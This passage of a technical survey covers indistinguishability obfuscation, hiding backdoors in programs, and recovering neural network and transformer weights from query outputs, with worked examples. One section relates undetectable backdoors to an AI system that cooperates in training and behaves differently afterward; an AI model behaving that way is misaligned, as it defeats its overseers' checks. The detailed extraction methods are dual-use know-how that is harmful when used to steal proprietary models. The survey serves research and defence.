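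For larger circuits, the owner encrypts the circuit with fully homomorphic encryption and publishes it, and the holder runs it without decrypting it. A small program, obfuscated by the first method, then decrypts the answer if the holder supplies a proof that they ran the circuit correctly. The owner encrypts the circuit under two keys but puts only one decryption key in the program. Either key would give the same answers, so iO hides which one the program contains. The security proof can therefore replace one encrypted circuit with an equivalent one while the program uses the key for the other.

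The encoding of the matrix entries relied on a new assumption about multilinear maps, which researchers later showed to be insecure, as Lu, Mazor and colleagues, in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2026), recount. In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai replaced it with better-studied assumptions. They proved in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* that iO exists for all polynomial-size circuits if four things are true:

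- Learning with errors (LWE) is hard.
- A version of noisy parity is hard, with arithmetic modulo a large prime and only a small fraction of wrong equations.
- There is a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits.
- A problem related to discrete logarithms, called the decision linear problem, is hard in groups with a special multiplication called a bilinear map.

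Each assumption must hold even against attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called the result amazing in theory but "not even remotely close to being practical", because simple calculations would take days.

A large quantum computer would break the fourth assumption. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) reports that nobody has yet used well-founded assumptions to build an iO scheme without this weakness. The threat already matters to anyone shipping an obfuscated program, because a buyer can keep the file until such a computer exists.

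### The search for a lattice-based replacement

Lattices are the natural alternative here too. But Branco, Jain and Srinivasan point out in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (2025) that every lattice-based candidate depends on a new, non-standard assumption, and that researchers have broken many of these assumptions. Cini, Lai and Woo describe the same pattern in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (2025) for designs that publish an encrypted program together with hints for decrypting its answers. Their own design makes the hints as random as correct decryption allows, but it also needs a new assumption, Equivocal LWE.

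Branco, Jain and Srinivasan prove that, if LWE is hard enough, anyone who can obfuscate pseudorandom functions with random keys, in a sense similar to iO, can obfuscate every circuit. Cryptographers can therefore concentrate on one kind of function, whose outputs already look random. The guarantee is weaker than virtual black-box obfuscation with auxiliary input, so the result is consistent with the theorem that pseudorandom functions have no obfuscation of that stronger kind.

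*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) uses a related idea. To obfuscate a program C, it adds a hash of the input, which is a fixed, random-looking scramble of it, to C's output. The sum looks random, so a method for obfuscating pseudorandom functions can handle it. The holder runs the obfuscated program, computes the same hash, and subtracts it to get C's answer. The security proof treats the hash as an idealised random function. Besides LWE, it also assumes evasive LWE and one new assumption. In slides from June 2025, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) acknowledges recent attacks on evasive LWE and proposes changes to avoid them.

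Earlier methods built iO from functional encryption, in which a special key takes an encryption of x and reveals C(x) but nothing else about x. For every input bit, the holder had to compute a new encryption inside the previous decryption. Diamond iO replaces this step with matrix products, which Suegami and colleagues estimate to be at least 2^118 times faster. The matrix products take less than 10^−31 percent of the estimated running time, and decryption takes nearly all of it. The June 2026 version of their paper still describes iO as "far from practical".

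According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, Zero Knowledge's report of an interview with the team, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. A function of four bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a table of its answers would fit on one line. The 2025 implementation was also incomplete. According to Suegami's slides, it encrypted a fixed key instead of a whole circuit, and its parameters might have been too small to be secure.

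*Machina iO*, the PSE team's 2026 roadmap, lists 64-bit inputs as a goal and calls this the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale".

### How small an obfuscated program can be

Better engineering could reduce this overhead, but Lu and colleagues proved that it cannot remove all of it. An efficient general-purpose iO must add at least on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit with s gates, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. For a circuit with a trillion gates, s/log s is about 25 billion, or 2.5% of the original, up to a constant factor. The proof relies on the difficulty of finding a nearly smallest circuit for a function with many output bits.

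An overhead of this size would hardly matter to a seller. Lu and colleagues have a second, more restrictive result about programs that consult a large database. A seller might hope to obfuscate only a short program and leave the database outside, unchanged. Under the same assumption, no general iO can do this while keeping the obfuscated program's size independent of the database's, even if the obfuscator reads the whole database first. A company therefore could not rely on general-purpose iO to protect a small search program that uses a huge public library of documents.

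### Hiding a change from someone who has the code

Obfuscation can also help a program's author hide a backdoor from people who inspect the code. A backdoor is a change that makes a program behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studies when a defender who has the code can recognise a trigger as it arrives.

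"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" defines a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a distribution D of typical inputs and a function f from a known class. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from D. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class, which must differ from f at x* but on at most a tiny fraction ε of inputs drawn from D. The defender receives either f with a random input from D or f* with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received. The trigger must be random and drawn after f is chosen. Otherwise the attacker could choose an f that already has an unusual answer at x* and remove that answer in f*, leaving the defender no way to tell which function is the original.

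If the class is efficiently PAC learnable, the defender can win by learning a fresh copy of the function. Suppose f* differs from f on one input in a million, and 7,400 examples are enough to learn the class with 99% accuracy and 99% confidence, as in the earlier calculation. The defender draws 7,400 typical inputs and labels them with the function received. The chance that f and f* differ on any of these inputs is at most 0.74%, so the learner almost always produces a close copy of f, even when the labels come from f*. If the copy disagrees with the received function on the input in question, the defender raises the alarm. This test is right more than 97% of the time, and repeating it with smaller error settings improves the odds.

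Decision trees allow a much quicker check when inputs are uniformly random. A random input reaches a particular leaf after 20 or more tests with probability at most 2^−20, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves it reaches any leaf that deep less than 0.1% of the time. If f and f* differ on at most one input in 2^50, their paths for the trigger must contain at least 50 tests between them, because the trees also disagree on every input that matches the trigger on the bits tested along either path. The path in f almost certainly has fewer than 20 tests, which leaves more than 30 for f*. The defender can therefore check an input by running f* on it once and counting the tests.

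Christiano and colleagues prove that, if iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for general circuits. The attacker obfuscates a pseudorandom function F_k with one-bit answers. The altered program contains a "punctured" key, which gives the right answer everywhere except at x*, and a stored wrong answer for x*.

The proof uses an intermediate program that has the punctured key but stores the right answer for the trigger. This program computes the same function as the original, so iO hides the difference between them. Changing the stored answer from right to wrong is also undetectable, because the punctured key gives no efficient way to tell which answer is right. The defender therefore cannot recognise the backdoor, even given both the code and the trigger.

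Learnability is sufficient for defence but not necessary. Christiano and colleagues use a huge random lookup table to construct a class that a defender can protect but no efficient learner can learn. They do not know of a natural example. They are interested in backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates during training and behaves differently afterwards. They note that the analogy is imperfect because such a system need not work with a randomly chosen trigger.

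### A model in a perfect black box

No perfect black-box obfuscator exists for programs in general, but if a company had one for its language model, it could sell the obfuscated model as a file that buyers run on their own computers. Buyers could not read the weights, see the values of individual neurons, or use an algorithm like Boix-Adserà's that depends on those values.

Each buyer still has query access, limited only by computing power, so obfuscation cannot protect anything that an outsider can learn from queries. Suppose one component of the model implements an automaton with 100 states and its answers are visible in the output. L* needs about 31,000 membership queries to reconstruct it. If a provider allowed 1,000 queries a day, this would take about a month, during which the provider could notice and close the account. A buyer who can run the file 1,000 times a second would finish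 in about half a minute without the company knowing.

The company could build a query counter into the program, but the buyer could save a copy first and restore it when the counter ran out. In *MachinaIO*, Sora and Enrico, from the team behind Diamond iO, suggest storing changing information like this count on the Ethereum blockchain, since iO itself covers only programs without memory. A model that had to consult a blockchain before answering would again depend on an outside service.

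The file is also already a functional copy, so the buyer doesn't need to learn anything to have one. Obfuscation does not stop anyone from duplicating the file and passing it on, and the company cannot withdraw it.

Obfuscation would protect information that the answers do not reveal. A buyer could not extract a signing key, read the model's architecture, or continue training from the original weights. With iO instead of a perfect black box, the buyer would learn no more than from any other program of the same size with exactly the same behaviour. This could still be valuable if the company blocks one of the model's abilities with a filter. If an equally large model without that ability would give exactly the same answers, iO would hide the ability as well as removing it would. But the buyer would have to trust the company, because iO can also hide a backdoor.

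Present schemes are far from able to handle a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens is about 17,000 bits long. The 64-bit goal covers fewer than four tokens. A model with 100 billion weights also performs roughly 100 billion multiplications for each token it produces. At hundreds of logic gates per multiplication, that is tens of trillions of gates per token.

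Sora and Enrico would use the method of Garg and colleagues for larger circuits, which obfuscates only the small decryption program instead of all those gates. But this program has to check proofs more than 10 kilobytes long, or about 80,000 input bits, and the 2025 implementation could handle only a few input bits. The security proof also requires some parameters to grow like 2^L, where L is the number of input bits. The team plans to ignore this requirement in its prototypes, since smaller parameters do not necessarily allow an attack. The buyer would still have to run the whole model under encryption and prove that every step was correct.

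Researchers have designed much simpler ways to disguise models on customers' devices. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) analyses schemes that replace a weight matrix W with a transformed matrix W′. The device multiplies an input X by W′, and a recovery step converts the result into XW. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, applying two such schemes in succession is at least as secure as applying either alone. Like best-possible obfuscation, this is a relative guarantee. The recovery step also needs protection, because a buyer who could run it with the identity matrix as X would obtain W.

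## Recovering the weights of simple neural networks from their outputs

Keeping a network's weights secret protects them only if outsiders cannot work them out from its answers. For small ReLU networks, researchers often can.

### What the outputs determine

Outputs can reveal a ReLU network's weights only up to the order of the neurons in each hidden layer and the scale of each hidden neuron. Reordering alone gives a layer of 16 neurons about 21 trillion (16!) equivalent versions. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, point out that the scale of the output layer is fixed, because no later layer could undo a change to it. A copier can choose each hidden neuron's scale so that the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1.

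*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to 1994, when Charles Fefferman studied networks whose neurons apply a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. He proved, under suitable assumptions, that the outputs of such a network determine its architecture and weights, apart from trivial changes like reordering the neurons. But the theorem requires exact knowledge of the output on every input, so it doesn't show that a feasible number of queries is enough to recover the network.

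### Solving equations for a logistic regression

The simplest models need only algebra. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b called the bias, and turns the total into a probability p. The copier can reverse the last step:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n + b.

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in n + 1 unknowns, and n + 1 well-chosen queries determine them all. The all-zero input gives b, and an input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere gives w_i + b. For an image of 784 pixels, this takes 785 queries.

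If the model chooses among ten classes, there are 9 × 785 unknowns, since only differences between classes affect the probabilities. But each answer gives nine independent equations, so 785 queries are still enough. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues attacked models behind real prediction APIs in this way, using the precise probabilities the APIs returned.

### How a kink reveals a neuron

Hidden layers make the equations non-linear, but a ReLU network is still piecewise linear. A neuron is active when its input is above zero. As long as no neuron switches between active and inactive, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. When a neuron switches, the slope of the output changes abruptly, creating a kink. Every other neuron behaves linearly near that point, so the change in slope comes only from the neuron that switched.

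Suppose the hidden function is

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 4) + 5,

and the copier knows only that the network has one hidden neuron. Keeping x₂ at 0, the copier queries x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 and gets 5 both times, so the slope there is 0. At x₁ = 9 and x₁ = 10 the answers are 47 and 53, so the slope is 6. The two straight lines through these points meet at x₁ = 2, and a query there returns 5, which confirms the kink.

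The copier then queries the model one step forward and one step back from the kink in each of several directions. For each direction, the sum of the two outputs minus twice the output at the kink measures the change in slope, and it would be zero if the function were linear.

| Direction of the step | Forward | Back | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | f(3, 0) = 11 | f(1, 0) = 5 | 11 + 5 − 10 = 6 |
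| x₂ | f(2, 1) = 5 | f(2, −1) = 8 | 5 + 8 − 10 = 3 |
| both together | f(3, 1) = 8 | f(1, −1) = 5 | 8 + 5 − 10 = 3 |

The first two rows show that the weight on x₁ is twice as large as the weight on x₂. If the weights had the same sign, the last row would give 6 + 3 = 9. It gives 6 − 3 = 3, so the signs are opposite, and the neuron's input is a multiple of x₁ − ½x₂ + b. This must be zero at the kink (2, 0), so b = −2. Since the output is flat for small x₁, the neuron is active on the other side. The copy is therefore

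6·max(0, x₁ − ½x₂ − 2) + 5,

which is the same function as the original, found with ten queries. With 784 inputs, the same measurements take about 3,100 queries at each kink.

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov described this kind of attack as codebreaking. Like a block cipher such as AES, a network alternates linear steps with fixed non-linear ones, and its secret weights correspond to the key. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) explain that the network is easier to break because cipher designers make sure that changing a single input bit disturbs many of the non-linear steps, whereas a small enough change to a ReLU network's input usually disturbs none.

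### Working through the layers

A neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a flat surface, which is a straight line if the network has two inputs. The surface of a deeper neuron bends wherever it crosses the surface of an earlier one. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues give an example with two inputs, three neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second. The neurons' three straight lines and two bent ones divide the plane into 18 regions.

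After recovering the first layer, the copier can calculate that layer's outputs for any query. These outputs are the inputs to the second layer, so the copier can repeat the procedure on the second layer and then the third.

At any one kink, some neurons in the previous layer are inactive, and the copier learns nothing about the weights attached to them. One kink might give (2, 6, ?, 4, ?) and another (1, 3, ?, ?, 5). The first two numbers have the same ratio in both lists, which suggests that the kinks belong to the same neuron. Halving the first list and combining it with the second gives (1, 3, ?, 2, 5). Another of this neuron's kinks, where the third neuron in the previous layer is active, can fill the remaining gap.

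The copier must also find each neuron's sign, meaning which side of its kink it is active on. In the example above, the flat side showed this, but with several neurons the output usually slopes on both sides. In a network with a single hidden layer, a wrong guess is easy to correct. Since max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), the mistake changes the copy only by a linear term, which the copier can measure and add back. In a deeper network, the copier needs the right signs before it can calculate the inputs to the next layer. The 2020 attack took exponential time to find them, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 possible combinations of signs.

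In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial-time method called the neuron wiggle. Starting at a kink, the copier nudges the input both ways along the direction that changes the neuron's input most. An inactive neuron blocks the change, so the output usually moves more on the active side. The copier repeats this at many kinks and takes a majority vote on which side is active.

### From three layers to eight

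In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues, and separately Rolnick and Kording, recovered ReLU networks with one or two hidden layers. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov then extracted a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, which had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 weights. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour. They designed their method for networks of any depth but tested it on at most three hidden layers.

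Canales-Martínez and colleagues worked with a much larger network, which had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and 1.2 million weights. They found the signs of all but ten neurons. However, they assumed the copier already knew the weights up to sign. Foerster and colleagues tested that assumption in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*. On a network with eight hidden layers of only 16 neurons each, they recovered three layers. After 36 hours, they had found only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth.

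Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues identified two reasons for this failure. First, a kink in a deep layer may not provide enough independent equations. If only two neurons in the first layer are active near it, the inputs to all later layers can vary in only two independent ways, and the copier cannot determine three unknown weights. In the fourth layer of one test network, only about 6% of kinks determined the weights uniquely. Each of the other kinks still narrows the weights to a limited family, and the copier can look for weights that belong to the families of two kinks. This made at least 90% of the kinks usable.

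Second, neurons in deeper layers can look like neurons in the target layer. If the layers in between have the same neurons active at two kinks, they act as one fixed linear step, and the measurements from the two kinks match as though they came from the target layer. To detect this, the copier predicts where a candidate neuron's surface should continue and checks the prediction with queries. If the surface bends where no known neuron switches, the candidate belongs to a deeper layer.

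With these corrections, the team carried out the first complete attacks on trained networks with eight hidden layers, each eight neurons wide. The attack on the larger network, which was trained on small colour photographs, took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours. The copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's on about 74% of the inputs tested.

That figure is more informative than the share of weights recovered, which was 99.9% of those that can affect the output. The network has 3,072 inputs, so almost 98% of its roughly 25,000 weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. A few missing weights in later layers affected the output for a quarter of the inputs. On another network, with 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer, where it found only 12 neurons, all imprecisely.

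### When the copier gets only a label

Many classifiers return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". This hides most kinks, because a small change in the scores rarely changes the label. Kinks show up on the decision boundary, where the two highest scores are equal. The boundary is flat except where a neuron switches, which makes it bend. To find a point on the boundary, the copier takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them, keeping the labels different.

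In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each bend gives one point on the line where a neuron switches, and two points determine the line. With more inputs, the copier also measures the tilt of the boundary on both sides of the bend. For a first-layer neuron, two bends are then usually enough to find the weights up to scale.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented the first polynomial-time attack of this kind in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). But in their experiments on trained networks, they read some values from inside the network that an outsider would have had to estimate with queries. They later ran the whole attack from labels alone on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. This network was built so that the weight vectors of the neurons in each layer were at right angles to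 one another, which makes the signs much easier to find.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) reported the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. Its main advance was a more efficient way of finding signs. The older method follows the decision boundary in both directions from a bend and compares the distances covered before a later neuron switches. The new one compares the boundary's tilt on the two sides of the bend. A neuron affects the scores only when it is active, so the tilt on its active side tends to line up more closely with the neuron's weights, or with their exact opposite.

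This comparison is unreliable at a single bend, but about 50 bends are usually enough to determine a neuron's sign, and the copier has already collected them to find the weights. In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, with all other values known exactly, the comparison found the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons in the second to fifth layers. Given the same bends, the older method was right for 337. *Normal Alignment* (2026) proposes another statistical test that also uses the tilt of the boundary.

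The complete attack recovered networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, except for neurons active on at most 1% of inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figures do not directly measure how often the copies would agree with the originals on real images.

Labels also contain much less information than scores, so the attack needs many queries. It took about 5.3 billion for each network with four hidden layers and 106 billion for each with six. At 1,000 queries a second, 106 billion queries would take more than three years.

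### The dispute over polynomial time

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues claimed that their attack takes time polynomial in the number of neurons and layers. The claim assumes that a polynomial number of queries will find bends for every neuron. In a 2025 paper, Ito and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring how often each neuron was active on random inputs. Their networks had 20 layers, mostly 256 neurons wide, and were trained on images of digits and of clothing.

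The most extreme neurons in each layer came closer to being always active or always inactive as depth increased, with the probability of their rarer state shrinking roughly exponentially. The number of bends found for a neuron was closely proportional to how often it switched, so a copier will almost never find a bend for a neuron that is inactive on only one input in a trillion.

The copy can safely leave out a neuron that is almost always inactive. But a neuron that is almost always active contributes to nearly every output, and missing it introduces errors into the recovery of every later layer. Ito and colleagues therefore propose cross-layer extraction. While such a neuron stays active, it passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, which merges with the weights of the next layer, so the copier can find the combined effect from bends in that next layer. The copy then fails only on the rare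 inputs that switch the neuron off.

Whether label-only extraction is polynomial therefore depends partly on what counts as success. Recovering every weight can take exponentially many queries. Far fewer may be enough to make a copy that is right on almost all typical inputs, though nobody has proved a polynomial bound for that goal either. The exponential trend was observed in one kind of network on two datasets and has not been proved. If pseudorandom functions exist, no attack can be efficient for every deep network, so any claim of polynomial time must exclude some networks.

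An attack can also run in polynomial time and still be impractical. The timings reported by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues exclude the step that sorts the bends by neuron. That step compares every pair, which they expected to take weeks for a million bends. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a faster comparison that reduced the time to sort 2,000 bends from 847 hours to about a minute. On a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, they used labels alone to recover the first two layers and 26 neurons of the third, all up to sign.

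### Convolutional networks of unknown architecture

Networks for image recognition often use convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. Because the same weights apply at every position, the copier can use kinks from many positions to recover them. Chen, Tang and colleagues used this to recover both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small classic network, from labels alone. The attack took about 2 billion queries and less than 13 hours.

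Earlier attacks on convolutional networks assumed that the copier knew the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma et al., 2026) showed that the copier can work it out from the recovered weights. At each position, only the pixels under the kernel have nonzero weights. The pattern of zeros therefore gives the kernel's size and how far it moves between positions, and the number of distinct sets of values gives the number of kernels in the layer. The method identified the architecture of every network tested, from either raw outputs or labels, with only a few extra queries.

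### What researchers have proved

The attacks on deep networks rely on rules of thumb, such as expecting the output to change more on a neuron's active side. For shallow networks, theorists have proved that efficient algorithms succeed.

In 2021, Chen, Klivans and Meka gave a polynomial-time algorithm that uses value queries to copy any ReLU network with one hidden layer, whatever its weights. The copy has a small average squared error on inputs drawn from a bell curve, but the algorithm is not guaranteed to recover the original weights. Two neurons with almost the same incoming weights and opposite effects on the output can nearly cancel, leaving kinks too faint to find. Such a pair has little effect on the output, so an approximate copy can omit it.

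In a 2023 paper, Daniely and Granot aimed for exact recovery. Their polynomial-time algorithm requires the weights to be in general position, which excludes coincidences such as two neurons switching along the same surface. Under that condition, it recovers networks with one hidden layer. It also recovers most networks with two hidden layers if the first hidden layer is smaller than both the input and the second, as in a network with 784 inputs, 100 neurons in the first hidden layer and 200 in the second.

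Exact copying needs some assumption of this kind. Without one, the networks described by Jagielski and colleagues, which output zero except on a tiny region, would be counterexamples. Neither theorem covers the eight-layer networks that Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues extracted, so the evidence for those attacks comes from experiments.

### What stops the attacks from growing

The largest results so far are tiny by the standards of commercial AI, and the biggest network among them was only partly under attack.

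| Attack | Network | Information available | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 1 hidden layer of 128, about 100,000 weights | Raw outputs | 3 million | Complete network |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 8 hidden layers of 256, 1.2 million weights | Raw outputs, and all weights up to sign | Not comparable | Signs of all but ten neurons |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | 8 hidden layers of 8, about 25,000 weights | Raw outputs | 930 million | Accurate on about 74% of inputs |
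| Ito and colleagues (2026) | 6 hidden layers of 16, about 14,000 weights | Labels | 106 billion | Same label on over 99% of random inputs |

In deeper networks, some weights can stay hidden even with plenty of queries. All of a neuron's kinks may lie where a particular neuron in the previous layer is inactive. The copier then learns nothing about the weight between the two, although both may be active together on other inputs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues recovered each layer of two networks separately and measured the share of inputs unaffected by any missing weight. In a network with eight such unreachable weights, doubling the number of kinks raised this share only from 74.1% to 74.8%. In the other network, which had none, it rose from 71.4% to 79.5%. Later work by Ito and colleagues (2026) recovers such weights with cross-layer extraction.

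Wider layers make the copier less likely to mistake a deeper neuron for one in the target layer. But they also require more kinks, and the work of comparing kinks grows faster than their number.

Limited numerical precision is another obstacle. Suppose the network in the worked example rounds its answers to two decimals, and the copier takes steps of 0.001 from the kink. The true values 5.006 and 5.003 become 5.01 and 5.00, so the weight on x₂ appears to be zero. Longer steps would solve this for one neuron, but in a large network they would cross other kinks. Small errors in one layer also distort the calculated inputs to the next. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues say rounding errors are the main limit on their complete attack, even though the network calculated its answers with 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits.

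Many deployed networks use 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, which hold about seven and three digits respectively. Abad and colleagues reduced the errors by using all of a network's outputs instead of one. When one neuron switches, the slopes of all the outputs change in proportion to the same list of weights, so each output provides another measurement of that list without extra queries. This helped most with 32-bit numbers. With fewer digits, it became hard to tell whether a step had crossed another kink.

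All these attacks also require inputs that the copier can change by tiny amounts. Language models accept only whole tokens, so their customers cannot change an input by 0.001.

These attacks also depend on the network's activation function. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends them to PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by an adjustable number instead of replacing them with zero. PReLU still has a kink at zero, and the attack remains polynomial even if the copier receives only the highest few scores. Smooth activations, which many newer networks use, have no kinks to search for, so a copier needs a different way to find the weights. Fefferman's theorem shows that smoothness alone does not hide them. Asselineau, Derbez, Fouque and Minaud have begun to extend the codebreaking approach to other non-linear activations.

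## Recovering parts of a transformer through its interface

Commercial language models are transformers. A transformer replaces each token of its input with a vector of d numbers, where d is called the model's width. It then alternates between two kinds of step. Attention combines information from different positions in the text, and feed-forward networks process each vector separately. The feed-forward networks are much like the ReLU networks that researchers have extracted, but a copier also needs a way to recover the attention weights.

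### Attention in three formulas

In its simplest form, an attention head takes the vectors x₁, …, x_N and produces one number at the last position. Its weights are a d × d matrix W and a vector v. The head first computes a score for every position i:

s_i = x_iᵀ W x_N.

The softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

α_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N)).

The output is an average of the numbers x_i · v, weighted by these shares:

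f(x₁, …, x_N) = α₁(x₁ · v) + … + α_N(x_N · v).

Developers usually store W as the product of two thinner matrices. Many pairs have the same product, so the outputs can reveal W but not which pair the developers stored.

### Learning one head

Bhattamishra and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers v and W exactly from inputs of one and two tokens. The learner may use any vectors as tokens and sees the exact output.

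With a single token x, its share is 1 whatever W is, so the output is x · v. Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Querying e₁, …, e_d gives the entries of v one at a time.

With two tokens, the share of the first is σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function. To find the entry W_ij, the learner uses e_i + e_j as the first token and e_j as the last. The two scores then differ by exactly W_ij, and the output is

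y = v_j + σ(W_ij) v_i.

The learner already knows v, so it can calculate the share α = (y − v_j)/v_i. Undoing the sigmoid gives W_ij = ln(α/(1 − α)).

Take d = 2, and suppose the one-token queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) returned 2 and 4, so v = (2, 4). Four more queries give W:

| First token | Last token | Output | Share of the first token | Entry of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 3.462 | (3.462 − 2)/2 = 0.731 | W₁₁ = 1 |
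| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 4.490 | (4.490 − 2)/4 = 0.622 | W₂₁ = 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 4.238 | (4.238 − 4)/2 = 0.119 | W₁₂ = −2 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 6.000 | (6 − 4)/4 = 0.5 | W₂₂ = 0 |

In general the algorithm needs d + d² queries, one for each unknown number. If v_i is zero, the learner cannot divide by v_i, so it adds a second vector e_p for which v_p is not zero and obtains W_ij + W_pj. If all of v is zero, the head always outputs zero and no query can reveal W.

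For a width of 4,096, d² is about 17 million. But the two thinner matrices often have only about r = 128 rows, which limits W to rank r, so at most r of its columns are linearly independent. Such a matrix has only about a million free parameters. The learner can then choose random vectors a and b and query the pair a + b, b. Each answer gives aᵀWb, which is one linear equation in the entries of W. A standard optimisation method that looks for a low-rank solution can determine W with high probability from a number of queries proportional to rd.

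Real APIs round their answers, which can hide differences in W_ij where the sigmoid is nearly flat. If W_ij is 10, the share is 0.99995, which rounds to 1 at three decimals, as it would for any larger W_ij. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this by shrinking the tokens until the two scores differ by at most ½. The share then stays between 0.38 and 0.62, where inverting the sigmoid magnifies an error at most fivefold. The learner must know an upper bound on the size of W, and the nonzero entries of v must not be too close to zero. Under these conditions, about d² queries are still enough, although a wider model or a more accurate copy requires more precise answers.

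The algorithm also works when a ReLU feed-forward network without constant terms follows the head. The learner queries every sequence twice, the second time with all signs reversed. Each score multiplies two tokens, so the reversal leaves the scores unchanged. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, subtracting the second answer from the first removes the ReLUs and leaves the output of a plain attention head. The attention step is trivial for one-token inputs, so the learner can recover the feed-forward network from them with a separate method for ReLU networks.

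### Several heads at once

Attention layers in practice contain several heads. In the simplified model, each head outputs a number, and the layer adds these numbers. Two heads with the same W always compute the same shares, so their vectors v affect the total only through their sum. Two such heads with v = (1, 0) and v = (3, 0) therefore give the same total as two with v = (2, 0). Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that, in general, no number of queries can identify the weights of several heads.

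*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, August 2026) showed that this is the only ambiguity apart from the order of the heads. Kim and Kim merge heads with the same W by adding their vectors v, and drop any merged head whose sum is zero. The outputs on three-token inputs determine everything that remains.

Their algorithm uses longer inputs to separate the heads. It submits one altered token, q + u, followed by m copies of q. In head h, the altered token's share is r_h/(m + r_h), where r_h = exp(uᵀW_h q). Compared with the output for q alone, the total changes by

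R(m) = c₁r₁/(m + r₁) + … + c_H r_H/(m + r_H), where c_h = u · v_h.

Each head's contribution shrinks at its own rate as the number of copies grows. If two heads have r₁ = 1, r₂ = 3, c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1, the learner sees 1.75, 1.267, 1 and 0.829 with one, two, three and four copies. These four values are enough to find r₁, r₂, c₁ and c₂. For H heads, the learner needs 2H values.

The results for each u come in no particular order, so the learner still has to match them to heads. Suppose u₁ gives the scores 1 and 4, and u₂ gives 2 and 7. A head's score for u₁ + u₂ is the sum of its scores for u₁ and u₂. If querying u₁ + u₂ gives 3 and 11, then 1 and 2 come from one head, and 4 and 7 from the other. The other pairing would have given 8 and 6.

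The whole algorithm takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. With randomly chosen query vectors it succeeds with probability one, but the proof assumes exact outputs and exact arithmetic. Kim and Kim came close to these conditions by calculating with 180 digits, and recovered every model they tested, including some with eight heads and a width of 128. When they rounded the outputs to ordinary 64-bit numbers, the algorithm recovered 99 of 100 models with two heads at a width of three, but only one of 100 with four heads and none with eight. Very different weights can produce almost identical sums of several such shrinking contributions, so a tiny rounding error can lead the algorithm to the wrong weights.

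### Complete blocks and smooth activations

A more recent attack works with far less precise answers. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a complete transformer block. The block includes attention, a feed-forward network, normalisation (which rescales each vector to a standard length), and connections that add each step's input to its output. The attackers know the architecture, choose the input vectors, and see the block's output vector at the last position.

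When all input tokens are identical, the heads together act like a single matrix. The attackers first estimate this matrix. They can then calculate what enters the feed-forward network for any one-token input, and fit a copy of that network to the observed outputs. They can use the copy to work backwards from the block's output to the attention step's output and separate the heads. Finally, they adjust all the weights together to match the complete block.

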